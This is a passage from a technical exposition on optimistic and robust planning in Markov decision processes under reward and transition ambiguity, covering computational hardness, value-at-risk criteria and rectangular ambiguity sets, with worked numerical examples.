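If a is the share of steps in which the policy takes action 1, the optimistic value in the running example at θ = 0.2 is

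10 · (0.9 + 0.1a + 0.2√(a² + (1−a)²))

This is 11 at a = 0, falls to its minimum of 10.82 at a = 0.31, and rises to 12 at a = 1. A planner who starts at a = 0.2 and takes small uphill steps ends at action 2, with a value of 11.

Larger steps don't help either. Suppose the planner computes the best-case rewards for the current policy, switches to the best policy for those rewards, and repeats. No step can lower the optimistic value, but the process can stop before reaching the best policy. Starting from action 2, the best-case rewards are (1.0, 1.1), and action 2 is already the best choice for them, so the process stops. The same procedure cycles forever under the robust rule.

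Jiang and Xie prove that the general problem is NP-hard for every transport norm Lp with p above 1, so a polynomial-time method for it would prove P = NP. Their proof uses the fact that finding the longest vector in an arbitrary region with flat faces is NP-hard. The feasible set of an MDP is a special region of this kind, so that result does not automatically apply to it.

With correlated errors, however, the difficulty does carry over. *Tractable Instances of Bilinear Maximization* (Zhang, Hadiji and Combes, 2025) studies linear bandits, one-step problems where an agent picks a vector x and earns x·r plus noise for an unknown r. An optimistic agent maximises r̂·x plus a weighted L2 norm of x, as in the formula above. Zhang and colleagues point out that when the agent can choose any point in a cube, this maximisation includes maximum cut as a special case. Maximum cut is the NP-hard problem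 of splitting a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

Suppose an MDP starts the agent in one of n states with equal probability, lets it choose one of two actions there, and then moves it to a final state where it stays. The agent's choice in each state doesn't restrict its choices in the others, so the feasible set of policies is an n-dimensional cube. If the starting states are the nodes of a graph, each deterministic policy splits them into two groups by action. When the reward errors are correlated so that the bonus grows whenever the agent chooses different actions in two linked states, the optimistic policy is a maximum cut. This argument needs correlated errors because, with a plain L2 ball, every deterministic policy in this MDP has the same bonus.

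### Why some optimistic policy is deterministic

Because the objective is convex, we also need to search only the corners of the feasible set. Every feasible x is a weighted average of corners, and a convex function's value at a weighted average is at most the weighted average of its values at those corners. So at least one of those corners does at least as well as x.

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that each corner is the occupancy vector of a deterministic policy. For each corner, some reward vector makes it the only optimal point. Every reward vector has at least one deterministic optimal policy, so the corner must be that policy's occupancy vector. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that the whole set consists of exactly the weighted averages of the occupancy vectors of deterministic policies.

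The same reasoning holds for any bounded set of mean rewards, not only a norm ball. The best case is still a maximum of linear functions of x, so it is convex. An optimistic planner therefore never needs to randomise, whereas a robust planner often does. This is useful in medical settings that rule out randomising, and Grand-Clément notes that randomising is difficult to explain to practitioners.

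Suppose x is an optimal policy under the optimistic rule and m is its best-case reward vector. Any policy that is optimal for m has the same optimistic value as x, so the planner can find an optimistic policy by solving an ordinary MDP with rewards m. The same approach can fail under the robust rule, as it did with the 69–31 policy.

In a small problem, the planner can evaluate every deterministic policy. Zhang and colleagues recommend this kind of search when the feasible set has few corners. But with four actions per state, each additional state multiplies the number of policies by four.

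### Exact solutions for each norm

Ruan and colleagues propose a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, for the cases where the dual norm is L1 or L∞. Neither case needs integer variables, which follows directly from the formula because occupancies are never negative. In general, the L1 norm needs them to choose a sign for each entry, since |xᵢ| is the larger of xᵢ and −xᵢ, and the L∞ norm needs them to choose which entry is largest.

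If the dual norm is L1 (transport norm L∞), the bonus is the constant θ/(1−γ), just as the penalty was for the robust rule, so the optimistic policy is the same as the nominal policy and only its forecast is higher.

If the dual norm is L∞ (transport norm L1), the bonus is θ times the largest occupancy. Since the planner is maximising over both the policy and the pair, it can choose the pair first:

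max over x of [r̂·x + θ · max over (s,a) of x(s,a)] = max over (s,a) of [max over x of (r̂·x + θ·x(s,a))]

The inner problem on the right is an ordinary MDP in which one state-action pair has a bonus of θ added to its reward. The planner solves one such MDP for each pair and keeps the best result, so ten states and four actions require 40 linear programs. In the running example at θ = 0.2, the two MDPs have rewards (1.2, 0.9) and (1.0, 1.1), with values of 12 and 11, so the planner takes action 1.

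Jiang and Xie's theorem on tractable cases covers both situations. Because it allows negative entries, its L∞ case needs two programs per entry, one for each sign. Half of these programs are unnecessary here.

| Transport norm | Bonus | Exact method | Action 1 at θ = 0.2, robust | Action 1 at θ = 0.2, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | θ × largest occupancy | one ordinary MDP per state-action pair | 50% | 100% |
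| L2 | θ × root of summed squares | search over deterministic policies | 69% | 100% |
| L∞ | θ/(1−γ) | the nominal MDP | 100% | 100% |

The L2 norm has no comparable shortcut. Jiang and Xie show that mixed-integer convex programs cannot in general represent its bonus exactly. Among any infinitely many feasible points of such a program, at least two have integer variables with the same pattern of odd and even values, so their midpoint is also feasible. But infinitely many vectors have the same L2 length, and the midpoint of any two of them is shorter, so it does not earn the same bonus. This rules out an exact representation over the whole feasible set. A planner who checks only deterministic policies has finitely many points to consider, though possibly far too many to check.

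*Convex Methods for Constrained Linear Bandits* (2023) and *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) offer a compromise. Both replace the L2 set with an L1 set that contains it, because an L1 set has few corners. For an MDP with d state-action pairs, the L1 ball of radius θ√d contains the L2 ball of radius θ. The planner then solves d ordinary MDPs, each with a bonus of θ√d on one pair. The highest of the d resulting values is at least the true optimistic value, but the bonus may be up to √d times too large, or 6.3 times with 40 pairs.

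Solving the original problem approximately can be worse. Zhang and colleagues show that if an agent always accepts a choice within a fixed percentage of the optimistic optimum, it may lose a constant amount at every step, no matter how long it learns.

### Does optimism lead to exploration?

Ruan and colleagues motivate the optimistic rule by exploration, because a decision maker may want to learn more about the MDP rather than exploit what it already knows. In the running example with an L2 ball, however, the rule picks action 1 at every radius θ, as the nominal rule does, so the decision maker learns nothing about action 2. Always taking action 1 has an optimistic value of 10(1.0 + θ), and always taking action 2 has 10(0.9 + θ). These values are 12 and 11 at θ = 0.2, and 110 and 109 at θ = 10.

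This is because the ball allows the same error in each estimate, so both actions receive the same bonus. A larger radius raises both optimistic values equally.

In a problem with several states, optimistic planning with a plain L2 ball can discourage exploration. Suppose an agent can stay in one state for a reward of 0.95 per step, or alternate between that state and another for 1.0 per step. At γ = 0.9 the nominal values are 9.5 and 10, so the nominal rule selects alternating. Staying puts all ten discounted steps on one state-action pair, which gives an L2 bonus of 10θ. Alternating splits them into 5.26 and 4.74, which gives a bonus of only 7.08θ. Once θ exceeds 0.17, an agent following the optimistic rule stays and never visits the other state. The L2 bonus goes mostly to the pairs a policy visits most, so it favours policies that concentrate their visits on few pairs. Under the robust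 rule the same term is a penalty, so it favours policies that spread their visits more evenly.

Exploration requires a set that is wider for actions the agent knows less about. Suppose the mean of action 1 may plausibly be off by 0.05 and the mean of action 2 by 0.5. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, these are the typical errors after 100 observations of action 1 and one observation of action 2. The planner can build the widths into the transport norm:

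‖δ‖ = √((δ₁/0.05)² + (δ₂/0.5)²), with dual norm ‖x‖∗ = √((0.05x₁)² + (0.5x₂)²)

At θ = 1, the two pure policies have these values:

| Policy | Nominal | Optimistic | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 10 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Always action 2 | 9 | 14 | 4 |

The optimistic rule now chooses action 2, whose estimate is lower but much less certain. The robust rule still chooses action 1, and no mixture does better under that rule until θ exceeds 2. The optimistic rule switches to action 2 when the extra width outweighs the gap between the estimates, which happens when 0.45θ > 0.1, or θ > 0.22.

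If the agent replans as it learns, it can return to action 1 after only a short time on action 2. Suppose the estimate for action 2 stays at 0.9 while its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n observations. After 12 observations the width is 0.144 and the optimistic value is 10.44, so the agent returns to action 1. If action 2 turns out to be better than first estimated, the agent keeps taking it.

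The widths have to measure uncertainty about the mean reward. Ruan and colleagues' quantile model weights transport by the covariance of the rewards themselves, which measures risk rather than ambiguity. If the optimistic rule used that norm, an action with noisy rewards would keep its bonus permanently, even after thousands of observations had established its mean.

Known limits on the rewards also change the shape of the set. If no reward can exceed 1, action 1 in the running example cannot improve. With the plain L2 ball and θ = 0.2, the best case for action 2 also reaches 1, so both actions have an optimistic value of 10 and the rule ranks them equally.

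Separate intervals are the most convenient choice. If the mean reward of each state-action pair can vary by up to w(s,a) regardless of the others, the bonus is Σ w(s,a)·x(s,a), by the same reasoning that Gadot and colleagues apply to the worst case. The bonus is linear in x, so the planner can replace each estimate with the top of its interval, r̂(s,a) + w(s,a), and solve one ordinary MDP. This removes the computational difficulty and encourages exploration.

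But intervals allow every estimate to be too low at once. If a policy divides its ten discounted steps evenly among k pairs, each with width w, its bonus is 10w with intervals, whatever k is, and 10w/√k with an L2 set that has the same widths and θ = 1. An L2 set therefore gives a larger bonus for visiting one poorly known pair often than for visiting many such pairs rarely.

### Other uses of best-case distributions

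Several reinforcement learning methods use optimism to collect data for a cautious policy. *ORVIT* (2025) trains an agent that learns by acting to find a policy that still works if the transition probabilities change. In each episode, the agent estimates the robust value of every state-action pair, adds a bonus, and takes the actions with the highest totals, which leads it to pairs it has rarely visited. The method also computes a lower estimate of each value, which it needs to set a valid bonus but does not use to choose actions.

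*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the two roles completely. Its target policy is risk-averse and must keep costs, such as safety violations, within a limit. The agent would explore too little if it collected data with that policy, so a second policy, used only for data collection, shifts towards actions with a high upper estimate of reward and a low lower estimate of cost.

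*Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (2019) applies a similar idea to conditional value at risk, the average return over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. The method optimistically adjusts the entire estimated distribution of returns. The paper proves that, for a fixed policy in a finite MDP, this adjustment gives an optimistic estimate of the conditional value at risk with high probability. The proof does not extend to searching for the best policy.

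Optimism about transitions requires a different calculation, because the best case depends on the value of each next state. One common type of set lets the probability of each next state change by at most a fixed amount. For these sets, *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* (2026) gives a simple procedure that sorts the next states by value and moves probability from the lowest-valued states to the highest-valued ones. For example, if three next states are worth 10, 5 and 0, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and each probability can change by at most 0.1, the best-case probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, which raise the expected value from 4.5 to 5.5.

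The name "optimistic" can also mislead. Song and Zhao (2020), in *Optimistic Distributionally Robust Policy Optimization*, choose the best distribution within a certain distance of a reference distribution, but their distributions are policies. At each update, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest estimated advantage (how much better an action is than the current policy's average) among all policies close to the current one. The limit on distance, called a trust region, prevents large and unreliable changes. With a KL limit the best new policy is

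π′(a|s) proportional to π(a|s)·exp(A(s,a)/β)

where A is the advantage and β is the multiplier for the limit. With a Wasserstein limit, each action's probability moves to whichever action has the highest advantage after a charge for the distance between the two.

Song and Zhao compared both versions with TRPO, a standard method that approximates the same update with a parametric policy such as a neural network. In Taxi, a small grid task about picking up and delivering a passenger, the KL version averaged −6 per episode and the Wasserstein version −58. TRPO never delivered a passenger and scored −200. On the simulated robot Hopper, the new method reached a preset score in 640,000 steps and TRPO in 1.15 million. On Acrobot, a swinging-arm task, the new method's final score was 14% worse than that of the best existing method. The comparison used only five runs of each algorithm. It measures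 the benefit of solving the update exactly rather than any benefit of optimism about rewards.

A follow-up, *Provably Convergent Policy Optimization via Metric-aware Trust Region Methods* (Song, He and colleagues, 2023), calls this kind of policy optimisation conceptually different from distributionally robust optimisation, which concerns unknown parameters. The agent chooses its own policy, so the policy is not uncertain. In the running example, starting from an even split between the two actions, a KL limit of 0.073 gives β = 0.126, and the updated policy takes action 1 in 69% of steps. The entropy bonus produced the same policy at τ = 0.126, and Brekelmans and colleagues' analysis shows that this policy protects against a set of errors in the rewards. The "optimistic" and robust policies are the same because both maximise π·r̂ minus a multiple of the KL divergence from the even split.

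## Derivation: worst-case and best-case quantiles

A policy with a high expected return can still do badly under reward vectors that the planner considers fairly likely. A planner who wants protection against them can aim for a quantile instead of the mean. The planner fixes a small probability ε, the risk threshold, and looks for the policy with the highest return level y that it reaches with probability at least 1 − ε:

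maximise y, subject to Pr(r̃·x ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε, x ≥ 0 and the flow constraints

A policy's value at risk (VaR), a term from finance, is the highest such y. Researchers call the planning problem a chance-constrained MDP and the objective the percentile criterion. Setting ε = 0 gives the worst-case return and ε = 0.5 the median, and planners commonly choose a small value such as 0.05 (Behzadian, Russel et al., 2019, *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*). *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) presents such criteria as a trade-off between optimistic and pessimistic views of the problem.

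In this objective, the reward vector r̃ is drawn once and applies to every visit. The occupancies already average over the transitions and the policy's randomisation, so the quantile reflects only uncertainty about the rewards. This suits a test case that Ruan and colleagues borrow from Delage and Mannor, in which many machines in a factory follow the same MDP. Random variation between machines averages out, but an error in the estimated repair cost affects them all. If an action's reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the agent always takes that action at γ = 0.9, the return has a standard deviation of 5 when one draw applies throughout, but only 1.15 when each step has an independent draw.

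### The Gaussian case

Suppose r̃ is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The return r̃·x is then normal with mean μ·x and standard deviation √(xᵀΣx). Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A normal variable exceeds its mean minus η standard deviations with probability Φ(η), so the planner solves

maximise μ·x − η√(xᵀΣx), with η = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)

η is 1.28 at ε = 10% and 1.64 at ε = 5%. When ε is below 50%, η is positive, so the objective is concave and the problem is a second-order cone program. It has the same form as the robust program for the mean, with η as the radius and the covariance matrix in the norm. A planner who fully trusts the reward distribution but wants a safe quantile therefore acts like a robust planner who cares only about the mean.

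In the running example, suppose the two rewards have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The objective is then 10(0.9 + 0.1a − 0.1η√(a² + (1−a)²)), which is the earlier L2 problem with θ = 0.1η. At ε = 10%, the best policy takes action 1 in 83% of steps and has a 90% probability of returning at least 8.74, compared with 8.72 for always taking action 1. The best policy mixes the two actions only when η exceeds 1, that is, when ε is below 15.9%.

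The cone program does not hold for every distribution. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), optimising the percentile is NP-hard for general reward distributions. Ruan and colleagues extend the Gaussian result to elliptical distributions, whose density is constant on ellipsoids around the mean:

f(r) = k · g(½(r−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r−μ))

Here k is a normalising constant and the function g sets how fast the density falls off. For the Gaussian, g(t) = exp(−t). Other choices of g give the multivariate logistic distribution and Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails than the Gaussian. In every case the return is μ·x plus √(xᵀΣx) times a standard variable whose distribution is the same for all policies. The same cone program therefore applies, with Φ as the distribution function of that variable.

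Elliptical distributions are symmetric, so they fit badly when an action usually gives a small reward and occasionally causes a large loss. A finite sample isn't elliptical, so the planner must first fit μ and Σ to the data. Only the reference distribution has to be elliptical, and the ambiguity set around it can contain skewed distributions.

### Ambiguity as a change of risk threshold

With a Wasserstein ball around an elliptical reference distribution, the robust rule requires Pr(r̃·x ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε under every distribution in the ball, while the optimistic rule requires it under at least one. Ruan and colleagues measure transport in the covariance-weighted Mahalanobis norm √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), so a radius of 0.01 allows probability mass to move by an average of 0.01 standard deviations.

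Their main result is that ambiguity then changes only the risk threshold. The robust problem is the nominal chance-constrained problem with a smaller threshold, and the optimistic problem is the same problem with a larger one.

The reason is easiest to see by counting the cost of moving probability. Write η₀ = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε), and suppose that y lies η standard deviations below the mean return, with η > η₀. Under the reference distribution, the return falls below y with a probability smaller than ε. To break the guarantee, the worst case has to push more probability down to y, and the cheapest to move is the probability just above it, between η₀ and η standard deviations below the mean. Under the Mahalanobis norm, lowering the return by one of its own standard deviations costs exactly one unit of distance. With φ for the standard normal density, the total cost is

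C(η) = ∫ from η₀ to η of (η − t)φ(t) dt = η(Φ(η) − Φ(η₀)) − (φ(η₀) − φ(η))

The robust η is the smallest value with C(η) ≥ θ, and the adjusted threshold is 1 − Φ(η). For other elliptical distributions, the integral of k·g(t) from η₀²/2 to η²/2 replaces the last bracket. C does not depend on x, so the same adjusted threshold applies to every policy. Ruan and colleagues rely on *Sharing the Value-at-Risk under Distributional Ambiguity* (2019), by Zhi Chen and Weijun Xie, for this half of the result.

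The best case works the other way, by lifting returns from just below y up to y. The optimistic η is the smallest value, at most η₀, for which

φ(η) − φ(η₀) − η(Φ(η₀) − Φ(η)) ≤ θ

Neither condition has a closed-form solution, but both costs grow steadily as η moves away from η₀, so the planner can find η by bisection. For ε = 10% and θ = 0.01, the search for the robust rule starts with the interval from 1.28 to 4. The first two midpoints, 2.64 and 1.96, have costs of 0.090 and 0.030. Both exceed θ, so η must be lower. The third midpoint, 1.62, has a cost of 0.0087, which is below θ, so η must be higher. Further bisection gives η = 1.65 and a threshold of 5.0%. The same search for the optimistic rule gives η = 0.97 and a threshold of 16.7%.

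In the running example, the robust rule takes action 1 in 74% of steps, down from 83% without ambiguity. The optimistic rule always takes action 1, because 16.7% exceeds 15.9%, the threshold at which mixing stops.

| Radius θ | Robust threshold | Robust η | Optimistic threshold | Optimistic η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.28 | 10% | 1.28 |
| 0.01 | 5.0% | 1.65 | 16.7% | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 1.4% | 2.21 | 26.8% | 0.62 |
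| 0.1 | 0.3% | 2.75 | 35.2% | 0.38 |
| 0.223 | 0.003% | 3.99 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.0001% | 4.76 | 57% | −0.18 |

At a radius of 0.01, the worst case lowers the mean by 0.01 standard deviations of the return, but it lowers the 10% quantile by 0.37. The quantile falls further because the worst case can use the whole budget on the 5% of probability next to it, moving that probability by a fifth of a standard deviation on average. For small radii, the quantile's shift is roughly √(2θ/φ(η₀)). This grows with the square root of θ, so a given increase in θ lowers the quantile most when θ is near zero.

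This makes θ hard to set by hand. Ruan and colleagues tune the threshold directly in their experiments instead, which works because at a fixed ε each radius θ corresponds to exactly one adjusted threshold. An observer who sees only the policy therefore can't tell whether the planner doubts the reward distribution or simply wants a safer quantile. As more data arrive, a planner who doubts the distribution can shrink θ, which moves the adjusted threshold back towards ε, while a planner who simply prefers a 5% threshold stays there.

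The size of the adjustment also depends on the shape of the reference distribution. For a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much fatter tails than the Gaussian, θ = 0.01 moves the threshold from 10% to 6.2%, compared with 5.0% for the Gaussian.

### When optimism stops being convex

For the mean, the optimistic objective is convex at any positive radius. For a quantile, the nominal objective already includes a penalty of η₀ standard deviations, so the optimistic objective becomes convex only after optimism has more than offset that penalty. While the adjusted threshold is below 50%, η is positive, the objective is concave and a cone solver finds the best policy. The optimistic rule then still penalizes standard deviation, but less than the nominal rule does.

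At a quantile level of 50%, the penalty vanishes because the median of an elliptical distribution equals its mean, and the problem becomes the ordinary linear program. With ε = 10% and a Gaussian reference distribution, the level reaches 50% at θ = φ(0) − φ(η₀) = 0.223.

Above 50%, η is negative and the planner maximises μ·x + |η|√(xᵀΣx). This is the optimistic program for the mean with radius |η|, and it is just as hard to solve. Ruan and colleagues specify that their cone program for the optimistic case is valid only below 50%. It places η inside a norm, which discards the sign, so above 50% it would penalise uncertainty where the optimistic rule should reward it. Behzadian and colleagues exclude thresholds of 50% and above from their bounds for a similar reason, and call that range risk-seeking.

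Optimism about a low quantile therefore encourages exploration only weakly. In the earlier case of a well-known action 1 and a poorly known action 2, suppose the confidence widths are used as standard deviations. Under the optimistic rule for the 10% quantile, the agent switches to action 2 at θ = 0.32, after the adjusted threshold has reached 59%, compared with θ = 0.22 for the mean. Delage and Mannor (2007), in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, treat learning as a separate decision, pairing the percentile criterion with a strategy for spending money, time or computation on actions that reduce the uncertainty.

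At large radii, each additional 0.1 of θ raises the robust η by 1.0 but lowers the optimistic η by only 0.11. Lowering the 10% quantile requires shifting only the worst 10% of the probability, whereas raising it far requires shifting the other 90%.

### Other ambiguity sets

A KL ball also works by changing the threshold, and its adjustment doesn't depend on the shape of the reference distribution. The cheapest way to raise the probability of an event from p to ε is to scale up all probabilities inside the event equally and scale down those outside it. The cost is then

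ε ln(ε/p) + (1 − ε) ln((1 − ε)/(1 − p))

For any continuous reference distribution, ε = 10% and a radius of 0.0207 give p = 5.0% in the robust case and p = 17.2% in the optimistic case.

*Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) covers a wider range of ambiguity sets. When rewards can take any value, the robust problem is a second-order cone program for divergence-based sets and for sets that restrict moments such as the mean and covariance. For Wasserstein sets it is a mixed-integer cone program. The integer variables arise when the ball is centred on a finite sample, because the planner must choose which sampled reward vectors may fall below the guaranteed level. Ruan and colleagues avoid them by using an elliptical reference distribution and a matching norm. Requiring nonnegative rewards makes the problem even harder, and the Wasserstein version becomes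 biconvex (convex in each of two groups of variables, but not in both together).

For an arbitrary set of distributions, a planner can give each event the highest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to it, and compute the quantile from those values. Such an assignment, whose values no longer add up like probabilities, is called a capacity. Liu and Schied (2025), in *Lambda Value-at-Risk under ambiguity and risk sharing*, extend this to a risk measure whose threshold varies with the size of the loss. They prove that the worst case equals the same measure under a capacity, provided that the threshold increases with the loss. For the elliptical ball, the capacity of the event that the return falls below y depends only on that event's reference probability.

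### The return-risk model

A policy chosen only for its quantile may have a poor average. Ruan and colleagues therefore weight the worst-case mean by w and the worst-case quantile by 1 − w, which gives

maximise μ·x − wθ‖x‖₂ − (1 − w)η√(xᵀΣx)

with the robust η from the bisection. They call this the return-risk model. Both penalties are norms, so the program remains a second-order cone program. At w = 1 it is the robust rule for the mean, and at w = 0 the robust rule for the quantile. In the running example with θ = 0.01, the policy mixes only while w is below 0.42, and above that it takes action 1 only.

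The penalties on the mean and the quantile come from different balls. The ball for the mean uses the plain L2 norm, so its θ is in units of reward, while the ball for the quantile is measured in standard deviations. The same number therefore represents different amounts of ambiguity in the two balls. The model also computes the two worst cases separately. Since no single distribution has to produce both, the model's forecast can be lower than the worst value of the weighted sum.

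Cone solvers slow down as the number of state-action pairs grows, so Ruan and colleagues also give a first-order algorithm, which uses cheap steps instead of solving large systems of equations. It keeps three copies of the occupancy vector, called x, y and z, and gives each one part of the problem:

- x carries the L2 penalty and the flow constraints. The algorithm shrinks a vector towards zero by a known factor.
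- y carries the covariance penalty. The algorithm projects a vector onto an ellipsoid, using bisection.
- z carries the expected reward and the requirement that occupancies are nonnegative. Each entry has its own formula, with negative results set to zero.

After each round, the algorithm adjusts a set of multipliers in proportion to how far the copies disagree and how far x violates the flow constraints. It stops when both errors are small. The general method, a variant of the alternating direction method of multipliers, has an error on the order of 1/N after N rounds. Ruan and colleagues also increase the step size every round, because this speeds up convergence in practice.

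They report that each update takes time proportional to the number of state-action pairs, up to a logarithmic factor for the bisection. This excludes an eigenvalue decomposition of Σ, which the planner computes once beforehand. Forming the vector for the x update also requires multiplying by the transition matrix, which takes longer if most states can lead to most others.

The model extends to uncertain transitions if the planner accepts a deterministic policy. The extended model has one occupancy vector for each sampled transition model, and its constraints require all of these vectors to follow the same policy. These constraints contain products of policy probabilities and occupancies, which linear constraints can express exactly when every probability is 0 or 1. The result is a mixed-integer cone program, which is consistent with the NP-hardness of quantile objectives under uncertain transitions.

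### Value at risk or conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst ε of outcomes, is the main alternative to VaR. Ruan and colleagues prefer VaR because it is easier to estimate when rewards have fat tails. In their test, the rewards of action 1 follow a t-distribution with two, three or four degrees of freedom, and action 2 has the same rewards shifted upwards. The shift is 5% to 25% of the size of action 1's VaR, or of its CVaR in the CVaR test. A decision maker sees 1,000 sampled rewards per action and picks the action with the higher estimate at the 10% threshold. The VaR estimates identify the better action clearly more often, even though the CVaR test has a larger gap to detect, about 1.8 times as large with three degrees of freedom.

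The test supports VaR when the planner estimates the risk directly from the sample. The return-risk model instead computes the quantile from only μ, Σ and the shape g, and it could compute CVaR from the same estimates. For a Gaussian, the CVaR at 10% lies φ(η₀)/0.1 = 1.75 standard deviations below the mean, which is also the VaR at 4.0%. Using CVaR in this model therefore gives the same policy as using VaR at a smaller threshold, and estimation error affects both in the same way.

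Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, raise three objections to the percentile criterion. It does not account for the mean, it does not account for how bad the outcomes beyond the quantile are, and it is not convex. The return-risk model addresses the first objection by adding the mean, and the elliptical reference distribution removes the third for thresholds below 50%.

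The second objection is more serious. Suppose two policies each return 9 with probability 92%, and otherwise one returns 8 and the other −100. Both have a VaR of 9 at the 10% threshold, but their CVaRs are 8.2 and −78.2. Such a pair cannot occur under an elliptical distribution, where the depth of the tail is tied to the standard deviation, but it may occur with real rewards.

Ambiguity weakens this objection somewhat. The worst distribution for the quantile puts most of the worst outcomes at a single level, where the quantile and the tail average are nearly equal. For ε = 10% and a Gaussian reference distribution, the worst-case CVaR lies 1.75 + 10θ standard deviations below the mean. Its gap from the worst-case VaR is less than 0.01 standard deviations at θ = 0.1, but 0.21 at θ = 0.01.

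Another common complaint is that VaR can penalise diversification. Two independent bets that each lose 100 with probability 4% both have a VaR of zero at the 5% threshold, but together they lose at least 100 with probability 7.8%, so their combined VaR is −100. Chen and Xie show in *Sharing the Value-at-Risk under Distributional Ambiguity* that this can't happen with the worst-case VaR over Wasserstein balls around certain reference distributions, or over sets based on convex moments.

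Lobo and colleagues propose an alternative for problems with known rewards and uncertain transitions, a weighted average of the mean and CVaR, and prove that it doesn't suffer from the optimizer's curse. If the planner's posterior is right, then on average a policy chosen for its posterior mean earns its forecast, and one chosen with any weight on CVaR earns at least its forecast. Ruan and colleagues also adopt CVaR when they extend their model to uncertain transitions. CVaR also doesn't need an elliptical distribution. BROIL, a 2020 method by Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik, maximises a weighted average of the mean and CVaR over sampled reward vectors by solving a linear program. With skewed rewards, a planner can run that program directly on the samples, whereas the cone program for VaR first requires fitting a symmetric distribution that hides the skew.

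## Theorems on dynamic programming: which rules can be solved state by state

The programs for ambiguous rewards rely on a fixed set of feasible occupancy vectors x. When the transition probabilities are ambiguous too, this set varies with them, and the planner does not know which x a policy will produce.

Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, show the difficulty with a two-state example. A machine earns 1 per step while it runs. After each step it keeps running with probability p, and otherwise it breaks and earns nothing more. Its value v satisfies v = 1 + γpv, so v = 1/(1 − γp). At γ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, the machine is worth 5.26. If p is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1, its mean is still 0.9, but the two possible values are 3.57 and 10, which average 6.79. To compute the average value, the planner can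 replace an uncertain reward with its mean, but cannot do the same with p.

Dynamic programming works with the values of states instead of x. For known transitions, the Bellman equation is

v(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a)·v(s′)]

with the sum over next states s′. Computing the right-hand side from a current guess of v is a backup. Value iteration repeats backups in every state, and each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. The method is cheap because each backup looks at one state and the values of its successors. Whether it still works under ambiguity depends on the ambiguity set and on how the planner scores uncertain returns.

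### Rectangular sets and the two Bellman equations

An ambiguity set of transition probabilities is (s,a)-rectangular if each state-action pair has its own set P(s,a) of next-state distributions and any combination of members is possible. It is s-rectangular if each state has its own set P(s), whose members give next-state distributions for all actions in that state, and any combination across states is possible. An s-rectangular set can limit how far the distributions for several actions in one state jointly deviate from their nominal values, which an (s,a)-rectangular set cannot.

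For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the two rules give

Robust: v(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s,a) of [r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′)·v(s′)]

Optimistic: v(s) = max over a of max over p in P(s,a) of [r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′)·v(s′)]

Suppose the machine has a fast and a slow setting. Both have an estimated probability of 0.85 of still running after a step, but the estimate for the fast setting is less certain. With γ = 0.9 and a current guess of 5 for the running machine, the backups are:

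| | Fast | Slow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | 1.0 | 0.9 | |
| Probability of still running | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.80 to 0.90 | |
| Worst-case backup | 4.38 | 4.50 | slow |
| Nominal backup | 4.83 | 4.73 | fast |
| Best-case backup | 5.28 | 4.95 | fast |

The worst case for the fast setting, for instance, is 1 + 0.9·0.75·5 = 4.38. Repeating the backups until the values settle gives 3.21 under the robust rule, 4.26 under the nominal rule and 6.90 under the optimistic rule. If value iteration starts at zero, the robust backup selects the fast setting for the first four rounds, because a breakdown loses little value while the estimated value of the running machine is low, and then switches to the slow setting.

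For an s-rectangular set, the planner chooses action probabilities π(a|s) in the robust backup, and the worst case is a joint choice for all actions:

v(s) = max over π of min over p in P(s) of Σₐ π(a|s)·[r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|a)·v(s′)]

Suppose the errors in the two survival probabilities can add up to at most 0.1. With a guess of 5, the worst case is 4.38 for the fast setting, 4.28 for the slow one, and 4.55 for choosing each with probability one half. A robust planner may therefore need to randomise, as with reward ambiguity. An optimistic planner does not need to, and chooses the fast setting, whose best case is 5.28.

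*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) traces robust planning with ambiguous transitions to the 1970s. In 2000 Robert Givan, Sonia Leach and Thomas Dean studied both criteria for bounded-parameter MDPs, where each transition probability and reward has a lower and an upper bound. The machine with two settings is one such MDP. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, developed the robust rule for (s,a)-rectangular sets of many shapes, including sets based on relative entropy. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem extended it to s-rectangular sets in 2013. They also showed that the planner needs some such structure, because computing the worst case of even one fixed policy is NP-hard for an arbitrary set, and the best policy may then have to depend on the whole history.

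The s-rectangular backup takes more computation of the two because it requires solving a small max-min problem in every state. Ho and colleagues reduce this to a few projection problems, each of which involves finding the closest point in a set. For sets based on the L1 norm, the L2 norm and divergences such as KL, their method runs several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers and is often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP.

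### When the robust equation gives the right value

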